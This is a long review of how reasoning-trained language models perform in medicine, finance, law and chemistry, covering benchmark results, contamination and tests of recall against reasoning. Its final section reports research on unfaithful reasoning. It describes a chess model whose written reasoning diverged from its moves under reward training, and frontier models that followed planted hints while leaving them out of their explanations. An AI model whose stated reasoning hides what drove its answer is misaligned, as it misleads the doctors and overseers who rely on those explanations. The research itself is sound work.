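| MedReason-8B | 50.4 | 24.4 |
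| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, SFT only | 51.9 | 32.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, SFT and reinforcement learning | 52.9 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.7 | 68.0 |
| o4-mini | 74.4 | 74.3 |

The misleading opening sentence halved MedReason-8B's score without removing any facts from its weights, so the model must have had the knowledge for many of the questions it now got wrong. Some of its earlier correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but the drop is too large for luck to explain all of it.

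The weakness was also easy to reduce. When about a quarter of the m1 training traces began with a wrong suggestion and then corrected it, the Llama model's accuracy after a misleading start rose from 45.3% to 53.8%. Its normal accuracy hardly changed, rising from 56.1% to 56.6%. The model's errors after a misleading start seem to have come more from failing to question the first idea than from being unable to find a better one.

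### Supplying the facts

A developer can test more directly whether a model lacks knowledge or reasoning by adding the necessary facts to the prompt. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, did this with GLM-4.6V, a general model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on 1,100 clinical calculations. Its accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5% when the prompt included the formula or scoring rules. Also adding step-by-step instructions for the extraction and calculation raised it only to 82.0%.

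Recalling the formula was clearly the main obstacle for this model. The instructions helped very little, but that is weaker evidence that its reasoning was sound, because a model that already writes out its steps gains little from being told to. GLM-4.6V could also run Python code, which may have reduced the arithmetic it had to do itself.

The facts supplied need to include the field's conventions. CKD-EPI, another formula for kidney function, has a 2009 and a 2021 version, and a model that recalls the wrong one may seem unable to calculate. Krohn-Grimberghe also found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators, so some of the model's apparent mistakes came from the benchmark.

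Even reading a patient's notes can depend on medical knowledge. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) describes a system that keeps the formulas in software tools. Of its errors, 80 came from extracting the wrong information and 66 from the tools. In one case, the model failed to infer from a prescription for atorvastatin that the patient had high cholesterol. This would count as an extraction error, but avoiding it required knowing what the drug treats.

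Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, combined supplied facts with reasoning training. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's traces for mathematics, for science, or for both. They then extracted general facts from R1's solutions to GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and put these in the prompt. In manual checks of 300 traces, none of the extracted facts gave away the answer. Accuracy on GPQA was as follows, in per cent:

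| Training | No added facts | With R1's facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics traces | 39.5 | 53.5 |
| Science traces | 41.6 | 52.5 |
| Both | 40.8 | 54.5 |

The facts alone helped more than any of the reasoning training did, and the gains from the two were nearly additive. With mathematics traces, the interaction defined earlier is 53.5 − 47.2 − 39.5 + 35.3 = 2.1 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero given the variation between runs. The results are also evidence that mathematical reasoning can transfer to science in a seven-billion-weight model that isn't specialised in mathematics.

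The test somewhat overstates how much knowledge the untrained model lacked, because R1 had already selected the relevant facts, and a short list of them narrows the search for an answer. In the dosing problem, a prompt that includes the Cockcroft–Gault formula also reveals that kidney function is relevant. A stricter test would mix the formula with several others that don't apply.

### Testing recall alone

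If the added facts help, the next step is to check whether the model already knew them. Li and colleagues turned the facts from the mathematics-trained model's GPQA traces into separate questions. The original model answered 72.3% correctly and the trained one 73.0%, so training had added almost no knowledge of this kind. Yet on MMLU-Pro, the original model scored 63.7% when its prompt contained facts from the trained model's traces and 59.0% with facts from its own traces. The trained model was apparently better at recalling relevant facts that both models knew.

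Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, examined recall more closely, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could reproduce it when shown the passage that led up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it that varied in wording and direction. For example, a question in one direction might ask where a band first played, and one in the other direction might ask which band first played there. The model had eight attempts at each question, and more than half of its gradable answers had to be right.

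GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without thinking first. Thinking helped models designed to think before answering recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but did not recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they had not stored. The questions needed no chain of deductions, so written reasoning can evidently help with recall itself.

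For the dosing problem, a developer could ask the model to complete a textbook sentence about Cockcroft–Gault, then ask for the formula by name, then give it a patient without mentioning the formula. A model that fails the first test probably needs the specialised text. A model that fails only the last test knows the formula but doesn't recognise when to use it, and training on reasoning traces that begin by choosing a formula may help.

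### Comparing one attempt with many

Repeated attempts can show whether a model is unreliable or consistently unable to solve a problem. Take two models that both have a pass@1 of 23%. The first has a 23% chance of solving any problem, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts is

pass@16 = 1 − (1 − 0.23)^16 = 98%

The second model always solves the same 23% of problems and always fails the rest, so its pass@16 is still 23%. The first model can produce the right facts and steps, but not reliably, so unlike the second it is a good candidate for reinforcement learning.

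The answer must be hard to guess, so for the dosing problem the checker should ask for the clearance as well as the dose decision. Calderon and colleagues guarded against a related error. More varied answers would have given the models more chances to be right by luck, so they checked whether thinking had only increased the variety. They found that thinking made the models designed to think right more consistently.

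The three tests work best together:

| Result | Likely problem | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt help, and the model can't state them in any context | Missing knowledge | Specialised text or a lookup tool |
| Facts in the prompt help, but the model can state them when asked directly | Failure to recall or select knowledge | Traces that begin by choosing the relevant facts |
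| Facts don't help, and pass@16 is much higher than pass@1 | Unreliable procedure | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
| Facts don't help, and pass@16 is also low | Missing procedure | Worked traces |

A model may have several of these problems at once, so the developer should repeat the tests after fixing the first. The model that recalled the formula only 30% of the time would still fail on 23% of patients once it had the formula. If most of those failures involved patients with a clearance between 45 and 60, the developer should check for a wrong threshold before suspecting an arithmetic error.

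## What have reasoning-trained models gained in medicine, finance, law and chemistry?

Models trained on reasoning traces usually outscore their base models on exams in their own field, typically by four to fourteen points. The gains shrink, and sometimes turn into losses, on questions unlike those in the training data. A newer general model of the same size often outscores the specialised one. The specialised models have their clearest advantage on tasks that depend on an organisation's own rules.

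### A medical model, stage by stage

*FineMedLM-o1* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical model that a team at Fudan University built from Llama-3.1-8B. The team started with 420,000 medical texts from the web. A Qwen model wrote two questions about each text and scored them for quality and complexity. Filtering left about 300,000 questions with ordinary answers. The team fine-tuned the model on these in three rounds, first on medicine in general, then on internal medicine, and then on endocrinology.

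The reasoning model QwQ wrote long traces for the most complex questions. The team fine-tuned the student model on 12,800 of these traces, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO) to 33,000 pairs of responses, each matching a better response from QwQ with a worse one from the student. DPO trains the student to make the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Unlike GRPO, DPO needs no checker during training.

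These are the scores after each stage, in per cent:

| Stage | Three Chinese exams | MMLU (medical) | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU-Pro (biology and health) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 | 67.0 | 55.3 | 53.8 | not given |
| SFT without reasoning | 50.2 | 71.4 | 57.7 | 54.9 | 50.6 |
| Traces and DPO | 56.2 | 78.2 | 58.5 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| Test-time training added | 59.6 | 81.4 | 60.9 | 65.3 | 73.6 |

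Training on the ordinary answers raised the average score on the six standard exams by 5.5 points, and the reasoning stage raised it by another 5.6. The reasoning stage added only 0.9 points on MedQA, but 7.8 on MedMCQA. If it had mainly improved reasoning, one would expect the larger gain on MedQA, because Thapa and colleagues classed about two-thirds of MedQA's questions as reasoning-heavy and fewer than a tenth of MedMCQA's. The stage may have taught the model facts from QwQ, or made it better at recalling facts it already had.

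The reasoning stage also changed the questions, the teacher and the training method, so the table can't show how much the traces contributed. In the better-controlled comparison by Thapa and colleagues described earlier, traces added about eight points.

Reinforcement learning may add little after training on reasoning traces. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, another medical model built from Llama, learned from traces that a stronger model had checked and then went through reinforcement learning. In Thapa and colleagues' tests, the second stage added only one point to its normal accuracy, though it helped much more after a misleading start.

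The last row of the table comes from a procedure called test-time training. Before the model answers a question, a search program finds the most similar example among the QwQ traces. The model trains briefly on that example, answers the question and then returns to its original weights. Training on the QwQ example raised the MMLU-Pro score by about nine points, whereas training on a similar example with an ordinary answer raised it by only two. Using the QwQ examples also increased the time per question from 15.4 to 35.1 seconds.

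The procedure carries a particular risk of contamination. The training questions came from web text, and exam questions circulate on the web. If the collection holds a near-copy of a test question, the search program will pick that example and give the model the answer.

### Two financial models with the same parent

Fin-R1 comes from a team led by the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, and DianJin-R1-7B comes from Alibaba Cloud. Both are versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained first on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and then with GRPO.

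Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Fin-R1*, collected 60,091 examples in Chinese and English. A larger Qwen model removed the traces with wrong answers and then judged the rest on seven criteria, such as whether the steps were consistent and whether there were at least three of them. Only traces that met all seven stayed in. The five tests cover calculations from company reports (FinQA), the same kind of calculation within a conversation (ConvFinQA), Chinese questions on financial business (Ant-Finance), the mood of financial tweets (TFNS) and a mixed collection of instructions:

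| Training | FinQA | ConvFinQA | Ant-Finance | TFNS | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 66.0 | 85.0 | 68.0 | 49.0 | 65.6 |
| GRPO only | 62.1 | 76.3 | 72.2 | 70.9 | 57.6 | 67.8 |
| SFT only | 73.0 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 68.0 | 61.4 | 71.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 76.0 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 71.0 | 62.9 | 75.2 |

Training on the traces helped more than reinforcement learning alone, and combining the two worked best. Without the traces, the model's output could become incoherent. When asked for a company's price-to-earnings ratio, the GRPO-only model produced a string of financial terms that included "apple banana". The SFT-only model set out the calculation correctly and reached 10, but gave 100 as its final answer.

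Fin-R1's gains are mostly in the two calculation tests. On Ant-Finance, it scored four points below the model it was trained from. Liu and colleagues report a lead of more than 17 points over the best models of the same size, but that lead is over a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which scored only 58.0%. Fin-R1's lead over its starting model is 9.6 points.

Zhu and colleagues trained DianJin-R1-7B on about 38,000 traces, most of them for the Chinese exam questions in CFLUE. They also included 1,800 customer-service dialogues with traces that explained whether the agent had broken any rules. Accuracy by stage was as follows, in per cent:

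| Training | CFLUE | FinQA | Compliance | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 66.7 | 55.0 | 71.4 | 33.8 |
| SFT | 75.5 | 80.3 | 93.0 | 74.9 | 34.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 80.3 | 77.7 | 94.5 | 76.6 | 37.5 |

The average rose from 59.3% to 71.7% with SFT and to 73.3% with GRPO. The compliance test alone accounts for 7.6 of the 12.4 points that SFT added. The training transferred slightly to mathematics, where the model gained about five points without any mathematical training data. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, is too small to mean much.

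GRPO raised the CFLUE score by nearly five points but lowered the FinQA score by 2.6. Zhu and colleagues suspect the FinQA score fell because every question in the reinforcement learning stage was in Chinese and FinQA is in English. Those questions were also all multiple-choice, while FinQA requires a numerical answer, so the model may have become better at choosing between options and slightly worse at producing its own answer.

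The two papers' scores can't be compared directly. The same untrained Qwen model scored 60.0% on FinQA in one and 66.7% in the other, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.0% and 79.8%.

### Law and chemistry

The evidence for law is thinner. Thomson Reuters' legal model was trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its published comparisons cover only the finished model, so they don't show how much each stage helped. The annotated court opinions described earlier give a clearer result, but the written thoughts added only 1.2 points on MMLU's humanities questions, most of which aren't about law.

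Legal answers are hard to check, which is part of the difficulty. A program can confirm that a clearance is 50 mL/min, but two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a clause is enforceable. Developers can use exam questions or another model's judgement instead, but both have the weaknesses described below.

Chemistry suits reinforcement learning much better, because software can check many answers. For example, a program can count a molecule's atoms to check that it matches a given formula. The research organisation FutureHouse used such checks to train ether0, a model with 24 billion weights, which Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) describe in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*. They started from a general Mistral model and used no continued pretraining on chemistry. After some initial training on reasoning traces, they relied mainly on reinforcement learning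 with about 640,000 problems from 375 tasks. Ether0 beat both human experts and the leading general models of the time at designing molecules.

This is weaker evidence for reasoning training over more specialised text than it first seems, because the rewards also carry chemical knowledge. Each time the model predicts whether a molecule can enter the brain, it learns something about that molecule from the reward. Hundreds of thousands of such problems amount to a large specialised dataset.

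In chemistry, too, models can improve their scores without writing reasoning traces. Two of the models that Twist and colleagues fine-tuned became more accurate even as they stopped writing them.

### Why the gains may be overstated

Most of these models are trained and tested on questions from the same sources. Fin-R1's training data includes examples from all five datasets in its results table, and together they make up 43% of the total. Liu and colleagues give the size of the FinQA source as about 8,280 questions, which is the whole dataset, including the test set. Some test questions may therefore have been in the training data. Even without overlap, a model can learn a dataset's conventions, such as which year's figure to divide by when a question asks for a percentage change. This could explain why Fin-R1 beat its teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, on FinQA and ConvFinQA but trailed it on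 the other three tests.

DianJin-R1 shows how much it can help to train on data that matches the test. Trained on CFLUE traces alone, the model scored 71.7% on FinQA. Adding 4,851 FinQA traces raised that to 80.9% but changed the scores on the other four tests by less than a point.

The teacher model may also have memorised the answers. FinQA (2021) and MedQA (2020) were public long before DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. A teacher that has memorised an answer can write plausible steps leading to it, and a filter that compares only the final answer will keep the trace. The student is then trained on steps that did not produce the answer.

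On multiple-choice tests, a model can also find the right answer by eliminating unlikely options, without being able to reach it independently. Some questions are also faulty. Ren and colleagues found that many MedQA questions refer to an image that the dataset doesn't contain. Open-ended questions avoid the guessing but need a judge to score the answers. When the same team scored one set of answers to 500 HealthBench conversations, the official judge, GPT-4.1, gave them 0.247 and its smaller version gave them 0.420. That difference is larger than most of the training gains reported in this section.

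None of the main comparisons for FineMedLM-o1, Fin-R1 or DianJin-R1 includes a model trained on an equal amount of plain text from the field. This is the most important omission for comparing reasoning traces with specialised text. Training such a model would not be expensive. DianJin-R1's fine-tuning set contains about 53 million tokens, of which 41 million are reasoning and answers, based on the average lengths that Zhu and colleagues give. The German medical corpus that Doll and colleagues used had 9.5 billion tokens. A developer could train a second copy of the Qwen model on 53 million tokens of financial textbooks and regulations for about the same cost as the fine-tuning, then give both copies the same reinforcement learning.

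### Financial problems generated from scratch

Benchmarks can avoid reused exam questions by generating new ones. *FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) does this with 290 templates on 58 financial topics, from compound interest to cryptocurrency. Each template is a short program that fills in random numbers, writes the question and works out every step of the solution. Financial experts reviewed the templates and corrected 29 of them. The benchmark has ten versions of each template, or 2,900 problems in all, which take an average of two steps at the easiest level and four at the hardest.

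The researchers tested 26 models in four groups: leading proprietary models, finance models, mathematics models and general open-weight models. A final answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true value. The main score, ChainEval, also compares the model's steps with those of the program:

ChainEval = 0.9 × step agreement + 0.1 × share of correct final answers

A step agrees only if both its wording and its result match. These are some of the results, in per cent:

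| Model | Group | Correct final answers | ChainEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Proprietary | 84.7 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 82.0 | 66.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Proprietary | 29.0 | 51.2 |
| Fin-R1 | Finance | 52.8 | 58.1 |
| DianJin-R1-7B | Finance | 37.7 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 62.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General | 65.4 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | General | 32.3 | 43.3 |

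(The paper lists DeepSeek-R1 with the proprietary models, although its weights are public.)

Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 did worse on both measures than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they were built from. These results are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that fine-tuned finance and mathematics models can substantially narrow the gap to the leading models.

But the benchmark probably underrates models that write long traces. DeepSeek-R1's score of 29.0% is not a believable measure of its ability, since it solved 94.8% of MATH-500 in Zhu and colleagues' tests and the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 84.2% on this benchmark. The test cut responses off at 4,096 tokens and asked for steps labelled "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, which a program then extracted. The token limit may have hurt DeepSeek-R1. It is less likely to explain DianJin-R1's score, because that model's training traces average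 between about 800 and 1,600 tokens. But DianJin-R1 had learned to put its reasoning and its answer in separate marked blocks, and the program may have missed the answer.

The step scores support this reading for Fin-R1. Without the final answers in the formula, step agreement is 58.7% for Fin-R1 and 59.8% for its parent, so their steps were about equally good. Almost all of the 13-point gap comes from the final answers, where format problems would appear. The scores therefore suggest that financial training brought no visible benefit on these problems, but they don't establish that it did 13 points of damage.

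### Decisions from hospital records

Ren and colleagues made a similar comparison in medicine. They tested medical models of up to eight billion weights, and the general models they came from, on eight sets of exam-style questions and on MR-Bench, which they built from the records of 1,000 hospital admissions. In one MR-Bench task, the model has to work out which medication is missing from a patient's prescriptions. In the other, it has to choose the patient's procedures. Each question has eight options, and more than one can be correct. The wrong medications often include drugs known to interact dangerously with the right one.

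| Medical model | Parent | Exams, parent → medical model | MR-Bench, parent → medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6 → 58.4 | 40.4 → 41.0 |
| m1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6 → 59.8 | 40.4 → 39.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5 → 57.8 | 28.5 → 37.3 |
| AlphaMed-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5 → 59.0 | 28.5 → 37.1 |
| MedS³-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5 → 58.5 | 28.5 → 43.3 |
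| MedGemma-4B | Gemma 3 4B | 44.0 → 51.6 | 37.1 → 26.9 |

Every medical model in the table improved on the exams, but on hospital decisions the results depended heavily on the model each was built from. Those built from Llama improved a great deal, those built from Qwen barely changed, and MedGemma lost ten points. The clearest comparison is between the two versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, which share a training method. The Llama version gained nearly nine points but still scored below the original Qwen model.

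Some of Llama's improvement may have come from learning to handle questions with several correct answers, since it scored only 15.3% on the medication task before training. The benchmark's answer key is also based on what the doctors did, and another treatment might have been just as good.

Unlike the other models, AlphaMed learned through reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, without any traces from a teacher. It did slightly better on the exams than HuatuoGPT-o1-8B and about as well on MR-Bench. In Fin-R1, by contrast, GRPO without traces added little. Differences in data and parent models could explain this, but AlphaMed at least shows that a medical model can improve a good deal without training on a teacher's reasoning.

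The exam average also obscures a drop on JMED, a set of Chinese clinical cases. The Llama model scored 42.5% before medical training, compared with 35.2% for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B and 29.4% for AlphaMed. Both medical models had improved on most of the English tests, so their gains did not carry over to this Chinese test.

Qwen3-8B, a general reasoning model released in 2025, was the strongest small model on both measures, averaging 66.0% on the exams and 43.6% on MR-Bench. The best medical model, MedS³-8B, scored 43.3% on MR-Bench, and an even smaller general model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, scored 43.0%. Qwen3's pretraining data might have included the exam questions, but this is less likely to explain its score on MR-Bench, which the researchers built from hospital records for this study. A hospital could have got better results by using the newer general model than by spending months adapting Llama.

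Larger general models were further ahead, with GPT-5 scoring 64.1% on MR-Bench and Gemini 3 Pro 61.3%, though newer models have since replaced both. Their lead is too large for a model of this size to close by training on a few thousand traces. The comparison included no large model trained on medical traces, so specialised training might still help large models.

When they were released, some financial models kept up with much larger general ones. DianJin-R1-32B scored 86.7% on CFLUE and 80.8% on FinQA, about the same as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. By 2026, the general model GPT-5.2 was ahead. On English questions in the style of the CFA exam for investment professionals, it scored 83.8%, compared with 73.0% for DianJin-R1-32B and 54.1% for Fin-R1.

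### Noticing that a question can't be answered

Those last figures come from *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies questions with missing information. It removes something essential, such as the accounting standard or the valuation method, from exam questions in English and Chinese. A medical equivalent would be the dosing problem without the patient's creatinine. One version of the test also replaces the expected answer with "none of the above" and checks whether the model's explanation identifies what is missing.

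| Model | English: right option | English: names what is missing | Chinese: names what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 | 84.5 | 42.5 | 41.1 |
| DianJin-R1-32B | 88.3 | 29.2 | 5.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.1 | 20.7 | 1.1 |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 84.7 | 8.4 | 5.1 |

All four models usually chose the right option, but only Fin-R1, by far the smallest, could explain why in more than 40% of cases. Being able to explain a choice is useful for a financial adviser, and ordinary accuracy doesn't measure it.

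The cause is uncertain. Dai and colleagues say that Fin-R1's design makes it check conditions before it answers, but the only rewards that Liu and colleagues describe are for the right format and the right answer. The Qwen model that Fin-R1 was trained from was not tested, so the ability may have come from that model. The table of explanations covers only eight models that the team could run themselves, so it does not compare Fin-R1 with GPT-5.2 or other leading systems.

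The scores on the ordinary Chinese questions also call for caution. DianJin-R1-32B scored 13.8% on them but 86.7% on CFLUE, which also consists of Chinese financial exam questions. The team limited the models it ran itself to 1,024 new tokens, so many responses may have ended before the model reached an answer. If so, the English scores would be affected too, and GPT-5.2's lead may be smaller than it looks.

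### Private rules and running costs

The compliance test shows the clearest advantage for a specialised model. It uses 200 real customer-service dialogues from Alibaba's financial business, and each model must decide whether the agent broke company guidelines. Roughly half the dialogues contain a violation, so guessing would score about 50%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 67.5%, while DianJin-R1-7B, about a hundredth of its size, scored 94.5%.

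The difference comes mostly from access to the rules. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 55.5% when it judged each dialogue in a single step. When Zhu and colleagues led the same model through the guidelines one condition at a time, it scored 95.0% without further training. The general model could already reason well enough, but it lacked the list of conditions to check and their order, which DianJin-R1 learned from the 1,800 compliance traces. Thomson Reuters' legal model likewise performed best relative to general models on the company's own content.

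Training saved computing. The step-by-step system called the 72-billion-weight model an average of 8.15 times per dialogue, whereas DianJin-R1-7B needed one call. If every call handled the same number of tokens, the larger system would need about 84 times as much computing. The real ratio is likely to be lower because each of its calls probably produced a shorter response, but the saving would still matter to a company that checks thousands of conversations a day.

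The saving has to be weighed against the work of keeping the model up to date. If a regulator changes one condition, the developer of the step-by-step system can edit the instructions for that condition the same afternoon. The owner of the trained model has to replace the old traces with new ones, train again, and check that the model no longer follows the old rule.

A specialised model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a hospital can run it on a single graphics card and keep its patients' records in the building. The hospital can do the same with Qwen3-8B, which had no medical fine-tuning, so privacy is a weaker argument for specialisation than it may seem. Before paying for reasoning traces, the hospital could run the general model on a few hundred of its own past cases, with its own guidelines in the prompt, and see which mistakes remain.

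## Can the reasoning that these models write be trusted?

A reasoning trace can be useful as an argument that readers can check, but it is an unreliable record of how the model reached its answer. On medical questions, models often give the same answer after researchers cut or alter their reasoning. In one chess study, reinforcement learning made a model play much better, but its written reasoning became less consistent with the moves it chose.

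### Facts, support and faithfulness

A trace can fail in three ways, each of which needs its own test:

| Property | A failure in the dosing problem | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts are right | The trace gives the threshold as 45 | Compare each claim with a reliable source |
| The steps support the answer | The trace finds that 50 is below 60, but the model recommends the full dose | Hide the answer and infer it from the trace alone |
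| The trace reflects what produced the answer (faithfulness) | The calculation is perfect, but the model halved the dose because old patients with high creatinine usually need less | Change the trace or the question and see what happens to the answer |

The Knowledge Index described earlier tests factual accuracy. *Beg to Differ* (2025) tests whether a trace supports the model's answer, by inferring an answer from the trace and comparing the two. A trace that uses the wrong threshold can still support its answer.

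Testing faithfulness requires altering the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Suppose a researcher replaces "5040 / 100.8 = 50" with "5040 / 100.8 = 70", deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the model now recommends the full dose, its answer depended on that line. If it still halves the dose, it may have ignored the line or noticed the error and corrected it.

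Deleting a single step is a weaker test of whether a model relies on its trace. The line "70 × 72 = 5040" already contains the result of "140 − 70 = 70", so removing the subtraction should not change the answer even if the model does rely on the trace. This makes it hard to interpret a result in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), where removing any one step changed the answers to 486 medical questions less than 2% of the time. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a changed answer isn't conclusive either, because the edit may have confused the model.

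Researchers also use the word "faithfulness" to mean different things. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), it means that the trace is complete and consistent with the answer, which is closer to "support" in the table. The chess study uses the word in much the same way.

### A chess model that explains its moves

The chess models described earlier could write only moves. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* instead adapted a general model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could discuss a position in English. The model needed a lot of training, because at first only 8% of the moves it proposed were legal.

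The team, at the University of California San Diego, used a chess engine to create two main kinds of fine-tuning data. "Best Move" examples show a board and the best move, with no reasoning. "Best Line" examples give the next four to six moves by both sides, then the resulting change in the engine's evaluation, in hundredths of a pawn. For the largest runs, the team added smaller amounts of other material to both kinds of data, including English reasoning by a stronger model, so neither model learned from moves alone.

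After fine-tuning on 60 million tokens, each model went through reinforcement learning on about 16,000 problems. These asked it to play a move, pick the best or the worst of five moves, or list a piece's legal moves. The results were as follows:

| Fine-tuning data | Legal moves played | Average rank of those moves | Picking from five | Reasoning score, before → after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
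| Mostly best moves | 98% | 0.82 | 59.0% | 5.0 → 2.2 |
| Mostly best lines | 93% | 0.75 | 59.5% | 4.9 → 5.1 |
| Best moves, then best lines | 98% | 0.83 | 63.0% | 5.1 → 4.8 |

A rank of 1 means the best legal move and 0 the worst. The fourth column averages the scores on the two multiple-choice tasks. The last column averages three ratings, each from 1 to 10, that another language model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the traces for effectiveness, efficiency and agreement with the chosen move.

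Of the two models trained on a single mixture, the one trained mostly on best moves played better, but its reasoning stopped matching its moves. In one example, its first reasoning block considers moving the king to f2 and includes a vague remark about activating the rooks. The second block is empty, and the model then plays b2b3, a move that doesn't appear in its reasoning. The model trained mostly on lines played nearly as well, and its reasoning largely continued to match its moves. Its reinforcement learning was also more stable. Training on both kinds of data, one after the other, gave the best results overall.

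After reinforcement learning, the best-move model's reasoning traces were more factually accurate but less consistent with the moves it chose. The share of moves mentioned in the traces that were legal rose from 48% to 83%. A reader who checked only whether those moves were legal would have thought that the reasoning was getting better.

The benefit of training on lines is less certain than it appears in the table. In smaller runs with 15 million tokens, the reasoning score fell from 4.2 to 2.4 for a model trained only on lines and from 4.7 to 3.1 for one trained on the line mixture. The judge is also imperfect. Its ratings of how well traces matched moves correlated at 0.68 and 0.43 with those of two human experts, both of whom co-wrote the study.

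### Why the reward allows the mismatch

The reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose two attempts at the same position both end with the best move. One compares that move with two alternatives, while the other discusses the king and never mentions the move before giving it as the answer. Both earn the same reward, so the training method, Dr. GRPO, reinforces the irrelevant discussion along with the good move, as ordinary GRPO would.

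Fine-tuning on best moves had already taught the model to choose a move straight from the board, so it could earn the reward without using its trace. The researchers suggest that training on lines instead taught the model how positions develop, which it can use in written analysis. This is plausible, but they did not alter the traces to see whether the moves changed. Even a trace that matches the move could be a justification for a choice the model had already made.

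### Tests on medical questions

The 2024 fine-tuning study by Lobo and colleagues gave an early sign of the same problem. The team kept the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps in each trace, deleted the rest or replaced them with "(...)", and asked for the answer. After fine-tuning on MedQA or CosmosQA, the small Llama model more often gave the same answer as with the full trace, so the later steps seemed to matter less. Fine-tuning had little effect on this measure for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

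Lobo and colleagues had trained on answers alone for both of those datasets, much as the chess team had trained on moves alone. Learning to answer without steps may weaken the connection between the steps and the answer. But one of the Llama copies also wrote chains that repeated the same sentence, and cutting a chain like that removes very little information.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, using 14 models and four sets of medical questions. Two of the models had received reasoning training: HuatuoGPT-o1, the medical model discussed earlier, and a general model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They shortened, deleted, altered, added or reordered steps in the models' reasoning and let the models continue. HuatuoGPT-o1's accuracy went from 55% to 56%, and the distilled model's stayed at 60%.

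This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models still had the question and could redo any missing work. The test of early cuts was also lenient. Both models kept their original answer on 93% of questions after at least one of three cuts, and the mildest cut removed only the last quarter of the steps. For nine models without special reasoning training, asking for written steps changed accuracy by a median of −0.4 points compared with asking for the answer directly. This strengthens the case that the models probably don't need the steps for these questions.

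Xu and colleagues also edited the questions, in one case changing "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness". A Llama model still discussed the acute condition in its trace and gave the same answer. Across 11 models, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the trace's description of the altered detail. The figure was 80% for HuatuoGPT-o1 and 51% for the distilled model. In another 36% of cases, however, the distilled model changed its answer without mentioning the edit, so its lower figure is less encouraging than it seems.

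Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible, or at least not clearly wrong, in 98.5%. The problem was that the traces often left out a change in the patient's details. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. They distinguish this from reasoning that misdescribes what did drive the answer, and their tests can't establish whether that happens.

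*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. Three general models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were given 100 MedQA questions. When the prompt included a hint that named a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of its explanations. In a hospital, a model might similarly adopt a mistaken diagnosis from a referral letter and justify it entirely from the symptoms, leaving the doctor no sign that the letter had influenced it.

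### Does grading the steps help?

Process supervision can make a model's reasoning steps more accurate and bring them into closer agreement with a source. *GRACE* (2026) trained small Qwen models to answer questions about a supplied text. When the reward depended only on the answers, the smallest model's answers improved, but the score for how well its steps agreed with the text fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for the steps raised that score and improved the answers further.

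Researchers can also use a reward to address the mismatch between reasoning and answer seen in chess. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a model that found enough evidence to answer a question while reasoning, but said in its final response that there was none. The researchers added a reward for reasoning that supports the final decision.

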